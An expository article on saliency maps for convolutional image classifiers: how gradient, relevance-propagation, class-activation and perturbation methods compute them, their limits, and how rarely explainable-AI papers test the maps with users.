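# Saliency maps for convolutional neural networks and how rarely they are tested with users

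## What a saliency map is and what it is meant to do for a person

A saliency map is an image overlay that shows how much each pixel or region of a picture influenced the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to classes such as "train" or "horse". The amount of influence is usually shown by colour. In some maps, red regions raised the score of a class and blue regions lowered it; in others, warm colours mean a lot of influence and cold colours mean little. The maps come from explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of the work on them concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which were the default model for recognising images for years and which newer designs have only partly replaced. Anyone with labelled test pictures can measure how accurate a CNN is, but the CNN's output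 does not show which parts of a picture influenced it.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A CNN passes this grid through a series of layers, and the last layer holds one number for each class. The early layers apply filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. At each position in the picture, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the values beneath them, then adds up the products and a constant. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so it responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those.

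VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, introduced along with several sister networks, is a convenient example because its design is so regular. It takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and has thirteen layers of 3 × 3 filters, each of which sets negative sums to zero. Five pooling steps come in between. Each keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block and so halves the height and width of the feature maps, until 512 maps of 7 × 7 remain. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit draws on every value of the layer before, then turn these into 1,000 class scores, one for each class in the ImageNet picture collection. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

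p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k))

Here s(c) is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes k. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, a patch of the picture can make "train" more probable either by raising the score for trains or by lowering the score of another class.

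VGG-16 has 138 million parameters. About 103 million of them are in the first fully connected layer, which combines all 7 × 7 positions of the final feature map. A person can't tell from those weights which part of a photograph led to the network's answer.

ResNet-50 is deeper than VGG, but its final layers are simpler. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that stacking more plain layers made a network worse even on its own training images. They fixed this with shortcut connections, which add the input of a small group of layers to that group's output, so that the group only has to learn a correction. ResNet-50's final feature maps are also 7 × 7, but it averages each map into a single number and needs only one more layer to produce the 1,000 scores. ResNet and VGG are the networks used most often in research with participants. In *How Explainable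 AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found a version of ResNet in 42.6% of them and VGG in 20.6%.

A softmax suits pictures that show one thing. Where a picture may show both a horse and a train, the network can instead give each class its own score between 0 and 1, and a threshold decides whether the class counts as detected. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted VGG-16 in this way to the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, another public picture collection, and chose a separate threshold for each class because the network was better at some classes than at others. Each class then has four possible outcomes. A true positive is an object correctly detected, a false positive is one reported but absent, a false negative is one present but missed, and a true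 negative is one absent and not reported. When a classifier that gives a single answer per picture is wrong, it makes two of these errors at once. Labelling a wolf "husky", for example, is a false positive for huskies and a false negative for wolves.

### A train and its rails

Two pictures from Alqaraawi and colleagues show what a map adds to such an outcome. In the first, the network correctly detects a train, and the saliency map for the class "train" is red along the rails beneath it. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest as one possible reading that the network has learned to recognise trains by the presence of rails. The second picture contains no train, yet the network reports one. The map is again red in the lower part of the picture, on edges that look like rails, while blue areas elsewhere counted against the answer. Reliance on rails could explain both the correct detection and the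 mistake.

A spurious cue is a feature that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as rails in pictures of trains. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount the best-known case. A winning entry in the PASCAL VOC competition recognised trains by rails, boats by water and horses by a copyright watermark that many of the horse photographs carried, and for years neither organisers nor participants noticed. The classifier was a Fisher Vector model, an older technique with no deep stack of layers, rather than a CNN, although the case is often used to argue for explaining CNNs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares that model with a deep network on the same classes. For boats, the pixels that influenced the Fisher Vector model were concentrated at the bottom of the picture,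 where the water is, while those that influenced the deep network followed the boat as its position changed between pictures. The case is therefore good evidence that saliency maps can expose a spurious cue, but rather poor evidence that any given CNN relies on one.

### Explaining a model after the fact

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, which means it is produced after training to explain a model's output, without changing the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts such explanations with transparency, where a person understands the mechanism itself. The strictest form of transparency he considers is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) uses the term similarly,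 for a model that a human can think about as a whole. A handful of if-then rules would qualify, but VGG-16 does not, even with a saliency map. The map is closer to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which Lipton points out can be informative even though they don't reveal how the brain works.

Some researchers object to explaining opaque models this way and would rather have models that are interpretable by design. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses saliency maps as an example of explanations that leave out too much, because a map alone does not show why a network would label a certain picture a dog or a musical instrument. Müller also notes that a map shows where the relevant information is but not what the network does with it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds two objections. An explanation of an opaque model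 must be imperfect, since a perfect one could replace the model, and an explanation may lead people to trust a model without good reason. The first objection applies to explanations that imitate a whole model, which saliency maps do not attempt to do. The second does apply to saliency maps, but it is a claim about how people react, so it needs evidence from people.

Lipton doubts that the line between the two kinds of model is as clear as it seems in this debate. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. For CNNs the size of VGG-16 or ResNet-50, though, a person has only the output to work with unless a post-hoc explanation is of some use.

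### Five claims

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, observe that researchers still do not agree on what the maps are for. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, mention a range of purposes within a few paragraphs, as do older papers. The claimed purposes can be divided into five.

1. A person can predict the classifier. Someone who has studied the maps for a number of pictures should be better at saying what the classifier will answer for a new one. The test for this is an output prediction task.
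2. A person can tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Here the answer is already known, and the map supplies grounds for accepting or doubting it. If the answer is "train" and the red falls on a garden fence, doubt is in order. Researchers test this with a correctness judgement task.
3. A person can find faults in the model. This is the promise in the story of the watermark. Samek and Müller go so far as to say that a single test picture with its explanation can be enough to reveal such a fault, where ordinary accuracy testing needs a large set of pictures.
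4. A person can trust the classifier to the right degree, which means relying on it where it is reliable and not elsewhere.
5. A person can make better decisions with the classifier's help. A doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis should diagnose more accurately than one who sees only the suggestion.

The fourth claim is the least clear, because "trust" can mean several things. Lipton remarks that if it meant only confidence in a model's performance, a good accuracy figure would be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. He also describes a more demanding sense, which depends on which examples the model gets right as well as how many. A person with this kind of trust knows when the model needs supervision. Samek and Müller also value explanations because they usually make people feel better, even people who lack the knowledge to check them. A saliency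 map could have that effect and still lead to over-reliance, where people accept the classifier's answer when it is wrong. Higher trust ratings therefore support the fourth claim only if people are trusting the answers that are correct.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A developer who sees red on the rails may have found a fault. She may still be unable to predict the network's answer for a photograph in which bushes half hide the track because, as Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, a map does not measure how far the score would fall if a feature were missing. In their two pictures, the red lies on rail-like lines both when the network is right and when it is wrong, so a person cannot tell the two cases apart from the map alone and has to check the picture for a train.

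A map's usefulness also depends on the question the person is asking. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". In their example, a map that highlights fur texture is informative for someone comparing the two breeds but irrelevant for someone who wonders why the answer was a dog and not a cat. All five claims also presuppose faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier used. Because faithfulness is a relation between map and model, even a perfectly faithful map may not help anyone.

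### Three levels of evaluation

The standard scheme for testing claims of this sort comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They define a system as interpretable if it can be explained to a person in terms that person understands. They complain that researchers had mostly relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it, and propose three levels of evaluation instead.

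Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level application-grounded evaluation. Real users carry out the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher compares the diagnoses. This gives direct evidence but is expensive. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it, which lets the researcher recruit more people for less money. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces participants with a formal score, such as how sharply the class score drops when a program deletes the pixels that the map marks as important. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard such scores as most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation. They also say that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. A deletion score may provide evidence of faithfulness, but it cannot by itself establish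 any of the five claims, because each is about what a person can do.

One of the simplified tasks they suggest is forward simulation, in which a participant receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The idea is that understanding a model means being able to predict what it will do. Forward simulation is less demanding than Lipton's simulatability because the participant only has to predict the result, not work through the calculation. Alqaraawi and colleagues adopt the idea for CNNs, as do Kares and colleagues.

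Testing whether people can predict a classifier's answers is attractive because it replaces a feeling of understanding with a score. But to show that saliency maps help, researchers need a no-map baseline, a comparison group that does the same task without the maps. If a classifier is right about nine pictures in ten, a participant who knows nothing about it can predict nine answers in ten by correctly naming what is in each picture.

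By 2020 there were many methods for producing saliency maps, but few studies had tested them with users. Alqaraawi and colleagues, who ran their own online experiment, wrote that post-hoc explanations for CNNs "are rarely evaluated with users", and that to their knowledge nobody had evaluated saliency maps with participants on CNNs or models of similar complexity. They knew of user studies with text classifiers, and of one with an image classifier that only distinguished wolves from huskies, but questioned whether results from such simple models would hold for a CNN with many classes.

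## How saliency maps are computed from a CNN

Methods for computing saliency maps differ mainly in how they calculate a value for each pixel or region. Some trace a class score backward through all the layers to the pixels. Others stop at the last convolutional layer and use its feature maps. A third group alters the picture and measures how the score changes, and most of these methods need no access to the inside of the network. In the formulas below, s(x) is the score the network gives picture x for the class in question, and x(i) is one of the numbers that make up the picture, such as the red value of a pixel.

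Saliency methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A forward pass runs a picture through the network to compute its class scores, and a backward pass works back from one score towards the picture. The least demanding methods need little more than one pass in each direction, while the most demanding need thousands of forward passes for a single picture.

### Backward through the network

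The simplest map is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A CNN is far from linear, but for small changes to a given picture it behaves almost like a weighted sum. The weights are then the partial derivatives of the score:

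w(i) = ∂s(x)/∂x(i)

Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when x(i) changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 derivatives, three per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take their absolute values and use the largest of the three as the pixel's value. They use the score rather than the softmax probability, so the map for "train" does not show a patch that makes "train" more probable only by lowering the scores of other classes.

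Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that maps of ImageNet pictures were clearer without the signs of the gradients. The sign can depend on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. *SmoothGrad* also recommends capping the highest one per cent of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Some of what a viewer sees therefore comes from display choices rather than from the network.

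Even with these adjustments, a plain gradient map looks like scattered specks, many of them on parts of the picture that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The specks may be faithful because the network really does depend on scattered pixels, or the score may fluctuate so much with tiny changes to the picture that its slope at one exact point means little. To explore the second explanation, they tracked the derivatives at a single pixel while gradually changing a picture into a slightly altered copy that people could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, yet the derivatives changed sharply.

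Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average. A program makes n copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂s(x + noise)/∂x

Maps looked best with noise whose standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. Computing a map from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The map is smoother and lies more clearly on the object, but Smilkov and colleagues judged only its appearance, by eye, on 200 pictures, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to the method itself, because adding noise to a nearly white pixel can make it brighter than white, a value that no photograph contains. According to the paper, such out-of-range samples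 account for as much as 12.62% of the noise.

Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner map by discarding part of the gradient at each ReLU, the function max(0, z) that sets negative sums to zero in VGG-16 and similar networks. In ordinary backpropagation, a derivative passes back through a ReLU only if the sum was positive on the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) added the condition that the derivative itself must be positive. Suppose derivatives of 2, −1 and 3 arrive at three ReLUs whose forward sums were positive, positive and negative. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 2, −1 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 2, 0 and 0. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient. As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a pixel now stands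 out only if every unit is active and every derivative is positive along at least one path from that pixel to the output.

Guided backpropagation takes as much computation as a plain gradient, and its map resembles a line drawing, with crisp edges and little else. However, the map depends very little on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical, so the map for "cat" outlines both animals. Smilkov and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with three other methods and also found it the weakest at separating two objects.

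A different problem affects all the methods so far. Once a feature is clearly present, more of it may not raise the score any further, so the slope is zero even though the feature matters a great deal. This is called saturation, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

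If a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x, then the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A gradient map would therefore assign the input zero importance, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help here, since 2 × 0 is still 0. The product x(i) × ∂s(x)/∂x(i) is used because, in a weighted sum, a pixel adds exactly its weight times its value to the score. The product therefore measures contribution, while the gradient alone measures sensitivity. The maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph. A border between black and white can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Pixels with the value 0 also disappear, so if black is stored as 0, the map can never mark a black ball on a white background.

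Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, a picture meant to contain no information, to the actual picture x. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black baseline for photographs, so the pictures along the way are the same photograph at increasing brightness. The method averages the gradient over this path and multiplies it by the difference between picture and baseline:

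IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x(i) dt

In the example, f has slope 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and slope 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The values for all pixels always add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Completeness requires the pixel attributions to add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, so the program needs more points if they don't come close. The maps are fine-grained and can show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score. In a map of a retina from a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions count toward the diagnosis and their interiors count against it.

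Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad map from a bad model or from the side effects of altering pictures. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a nonzero value for a feature if the picture and baseline differ only in that feature and get different scores. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation violate it. Another, implementation invariance, requires the same map for any two networks that give the same output for every input. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique among methods of its type. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and supplies four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. These results do not show whether the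 axioms capture what a person needs from a map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the score as a quantity to share out. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, according to what each of them contributed, until the relevance reaches the pixels. A contribution z(j,k) is the activation of the lower unit j times the weight of its connection to the upper unit k. Since contributions can be negative, a rule has to settle how they share. The αβ-rule, which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends as working well in practice, handles positive contributions z⁺ and negative contributions z⁻ separately:

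R(j) = Σ [α × z⁺(j,k) / Σ z⁺ − β × z⁻(j,k) / Σ z⁻] × R(k), with α − β = 1

The outer sum runs over the upper units k, and the sums in the denominators run over all the lower units that feed k. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 has three inputs that contribute +3, +1 and −2, with α = 2 and β = 1. The positive contributions total 4, so the first input receives 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and the second 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The third input, which makes the only negative contribution, receives the whole negative share, −1. The shares sum to 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the step conserves relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the shares would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the map would omit the evidence against the class. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) describe β as controlling how much inhibition enters the result, in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*.

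An LRP map needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and it often uses the same red and blue as the train pictures described earlier. The same picture can have different LRP maps because practitioners choose and mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue samples, uses the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers and the ε-rule for the fully connected layer. The ε-rule divides each contribution by the sum of all contributions, positive and negative, enlarged by a constant ε. The constant matters when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of +3, +1 and −3.9 total 0.1, so without ε a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 30, 10 and −39.

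Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP violates implementation invariance. They give two small networks that always produce the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, networks f and g both output 1. The inputs contribute +3 and −1 in f, but +2 and −1 in g, because g subtracts the constant earlier. Dividing the output in proportion to these contributions assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The proportional method's differing results are a defect if a saliency map should describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly so if it should describe the calculation, because the two networks calculate differently.

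### From the last convolutional layer

The last convolutional layer is a natural place to stop. Its feature maps respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and they still have a height and a width, which the fully connected layers lose. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses them in networks that end like ResNet-50, with A(k) for the final feature maps and w(k) for the weights of the single layer after the averaging:

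s = Σ w(k) × average of A(k)

An average is itself a sum over positions, so it makes no difference whether one adds up the positions first or the feature maps first. Taking the feature maps first gives a value for each position:

CAM(position) = Σ w(k) × A(k, position)

Averaged over all positions, these values equal the score. CAM is therefore exact down to the final feature maps, and it takes hardly more computation than the classification. It does not work for VGG-16 because of the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Using CAM on such a network requires replacing those layers and retraining. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised the share of ImageNet pictures with a wrong top answer from 30.38% to 33.40%, so the map came from a slightly worse classifier than the original.

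Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by taking its weights from gradients. The network classifies the picture, and a backward pass runs from the class score only as far as the last convolutional layer. The program averages the derivatives over all positions of each feature map, which gives a weight a(k), then forms the weighted sum and sets negative values to zero:

Grad-CAM(position) = ReLU(Σ a(k) × A(k, position))

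Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Two 2 × 2 feature maps with averaged gradients of 0.5 and −0.25 are enough to show the effect of the ReLU.

| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top left position is above zero on the finished map. The other three are zero for different reasons. At the bottom right, neither feature map was active. At the top right, evidence against the class cancelled the evidence for it. At the bottom left, the evidence against the class was as strong as the evidence for it at the top left, and the ReLU set it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and they found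 that maps without it sometimes marked more than the desired object. As a result, a Grad-CAM map cannot show evidence against a class, such as the blue areas that counted against the wrong answer in the picture of the false train.

A typical Grad-CAM map is a blurry patch of warm colours. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of the image, so the map cannot show finer detail. It does respond to the class, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" highlight different animals in the same image. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the resulting Guided Grad-CAM map shows the cat's stripes and ears but not the dog.

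### By altering the picture

A more direct way to find out whether a region matters is to remove it. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covers one portion of the picture at a time and records the loss in score:

M(patch) = s(x) − s(x with the patch covered)

Occlusion is easy to understand and works with any classifier that returns scores. The map is about as coarse as the patch used to cover parts of the image. Sliding a 32 × 32 pixel patch across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 8 pixels takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, and Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM gives very similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation. Occlusion also misses features that can replace each other. If either of two headlights is enough for the classifier to predict "train", covering one at a time doesn't change the score, so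 both appear irrelevant.

RISE, a method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko from 2018, covers many places at once. It generates N random masks that leave each pixel visible with probability p, runs the network on every masked picture and adds up the masks, weighted by the scores:

M(i) = 1/(N × p) × Σ s(x masked by m) × m(i)

Here m(i) is 1 if mask m leaves pixel i visible and 0 if the mask covers it. A pixel's value is roughly the average score of the masked images in which it was visible. Even irrelevant pixels have an average score, so only differences between pixels are informative. RISE needs thousands of forward passes, and if it uses too few masks, chance differences between pixels appear as blotches on the map.

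Extremal Perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi published in 2019, searches for a mask instead of drawing masks at random. The user fixes an area, say a tenth of the picture, and the program looks for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the class score highest when everything outside it is blurred. Unlike occlusion and RISE, the method needs gradients, so each step of the search takes a forward and a backward pass. It yields a few smooth regions, and because the user chose their total size, a viewer can't conclude from a small region that the network used little of the picture.

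LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then hides random selections of them, records the scores and fits a weighted sum to the results. With z(i) equal to 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not, the program chooses coefficients v that minimise

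Σ π(z) × [s(z) − v(0) − Σ v(i) × z(i)]²

where π(z) gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. The map usually shows the superpixels with the largest coefficients as separate, sharply bounded pieces. LIME needs many forward passes, and it offers no protection against saturation: Sundararajan and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the altered pictures leave the flat part of the function.

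SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. The participants are M parts of the picture, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in the set S are visible. In the formula given by Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, part i receives

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

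The sum covers every set S of the other parts. If the parts are uncovered in random order, the fraction is the probability that the parts in S, and no others, come before i. φ(i) is therefore the average change in score when i is uncovered.

An example by Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule matters. The output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. The Shapley rule gives each input 0.5, because whichever input is changed second raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the first input 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller along the whole path from the baseline. Under both rules the values add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one rule is somewhat subjective.

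Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for images, because even 50 superpixels form more than 10¹⁵ different sets. KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the sets and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does. It weights the samples so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The map is made up of superpixels, like LIME's, but usually shows both positive and negative values.

### What stands in for a missing pixel

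A program can't remove pixels from an image outright, because a CNN needs a value for every pixel. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP therefore replace the removed pixels with other values, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline for the same reason. The choice of replacement values or baseline can change the result completely. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives the input a value of 1 if the baseline is 0, but 0 if the baseline is 1, since f(1) and f(2) are equal.

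Black is the usual baseline for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues ask that a baseline have a score near zero and convey a complete absence of signal. A score near zero alone isn't enough, because a picture of a microscope with tiny, deliberate changes can score zero for "elephant", and the map would then pick up traces of those changes. Random noise would meet both conditions equally well, but they prefer black partly because it may give cleaner edges. With a black baseline, though, the factor x(i) − x′(i) is zero wherever the picture is black, so the black ball is missing from the map, as it is with gradient times input. A white baseline hides white objects instead. In a chest X-ray, black isn't neutral, because it represents air. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

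Filling can also make a photograph unlike anything in the training data, as when it has a grey square in it or half its superpixels are missing. Its score may then fall because the square hid something important or because the network wasn't trained on such pictures, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Blurring, as in Extremal Perturbation, leaves a more natural picture but also some of the information it was meant to remove. Two people can therefore get different maps from the same method, network and photograph if they choose different fillings.

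### What the format cannot show

Better methods would not remove every difficulty, because a saliency map only assigns values to places in an image. If the map colours a cat's fur red, the network may have used the fur's colour, its texture or the outline of the body, and the map looks the same in each case. Selvaraju and colleagues note this problem in their own method, where a coarse map of a cat does not reveal why the answer was "tiger cat". Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, suspect that this ambiguity matters to users. A score for how hard it is to tell which feature a map points to appeared to predict where maps fail to help people better than faithfulness scores did.

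Saliency maps also don't show how the network combines features. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network applies to them. If a map has red on both the rails and the locomotive, the network could need both, or either one alone could be enough.

A saliency map cannot mark a feature that is absent from the image. If a classifier labels an animal a horse rather than a zebra because it detects no stripes, there are no striped pixels to highlight. The map may highlight the animal's plain coat, since stripes there would have changed the score, but a viewer will probably take this to mean that the coat was evidence for a horse. The same limitation applies to false negatives. When a network misses a train because the rails are out of view, the map cannot mark the missing rails.

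A subtler problem arises when a classifier responds to a property of the whole picture. If its score were the average brightness of n pixels, every derivative would be 1/n and the gradient map would be a single colour. If the score were the contrast, measured as the variance of the pixel values, the derivative for pixel i would be 2(x(i) − mean)/n. The map would then mark the brightest and darkest pixels, whatever they showed. A lamp and a shadow would stand out, and a viewer couldn't tell from the map that the classifier had responded to contrast rather than to lamps.

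Saliency maps are usually computed for one class at a time, mostly out of habit. Elisha and colleagues list Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients among the methods that explain a class without comparing it to an alternative. But Smilkov and colleagues had already compared two classes by subtracting one class's map from the other's and colouring the difference in red and blue.

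### Shapes and concepts in place of pixels

Two methods from 2026 try to show what matters in an image, as well as where it is, by changing the unit that receives a value. MorphoSHAP, by Prabhakaran and colleagues, keeps the Shapley rule but applies it to shapes. It finds connected regions that are darker or brighter than their surroundings, at every level of brightness, and arranges them in a tree with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. It then labels each shape with one of eight sizes and a category such as circle, rectangle or elongated. KernelSHAP estimates each shape's contribution, filling removed shapes with mid-grey. The output can be an ordinary saliency map or a list of contributions, such as +0.41 for a large elongated structure. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, a researcher can add up the contributions for each label over a whole class. However, the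 labels describe only geometry, so a large elongated structure could be a rail or the roof of a carriage.

ConEx, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), uses named concepts such as "yellow beak", which vision-language tools propose for each class and outline in example pictures. For each concept, ConEx averages the network's internal activations over regions that contain it and subtracts the average for regions with other concepts. The difference is a pattern typical of that concept. In a new picture, ConEx looks for regions where the activations match the pattern and LRP also finds relevance for the class. It then blanks out each concept's matching region and weights the concept by how far the class probability falls.

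ConEx comes closer to an answer a person could use, but its explanations can include only concepts on its list. It keeps a concept if the concept occurs often enough in pictures of the class and if the outlined concepts cover the object well. This favours parts of the object. Rails beneath a train, for example, could be left off the list even when the network depends on them, because they lie outside the train.

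## How often the maps are tested with people, and why so seldom

Estimates of how many papers on explainable AI include a test with people range from fewer than one in a hundred to about one in three. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers chose the papers they counted. None of the estimates is for saliency maps alone, so they give only a rough idea of how often the maps are tested with people.

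### The counts

The best-known figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of scientific publications and preprints, for English-language papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". Excluding reviews, they found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people with a background in the field scored each of the 253. They found an experiment with people in 128 and none in 109, and set aside the other 16 as off topic.

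Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254. In an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh recalls that she had expected 40%, or perhaps 30% on a pessimistic guess. All 237 papers on topic used words that suggest human testing, but 46% of them contained no such testing.

Suh and colleagues also cite three earlier counts. Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had tested with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

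*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer count, based on 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences where many explanation methods first appear. About 11% claimed to include a user study. The paper argues that the field should define its goals before it produces more methods.

| Count | Papers | Source of the papers | Share with a human test |
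|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 | One workshop, 2017 | 0% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | Explainable reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | Leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Scopus keyword search | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11% |

### Why the figures differ

The 0.7% figure is probably an underestimate, because the second Scopus search uses a narrow set of phrases. It includes "user evaluation" and "user test" but not "user study", the term most researchers in this field use. It also covers only titles and abstracts, so it misses papers that mention their participants only in the body.

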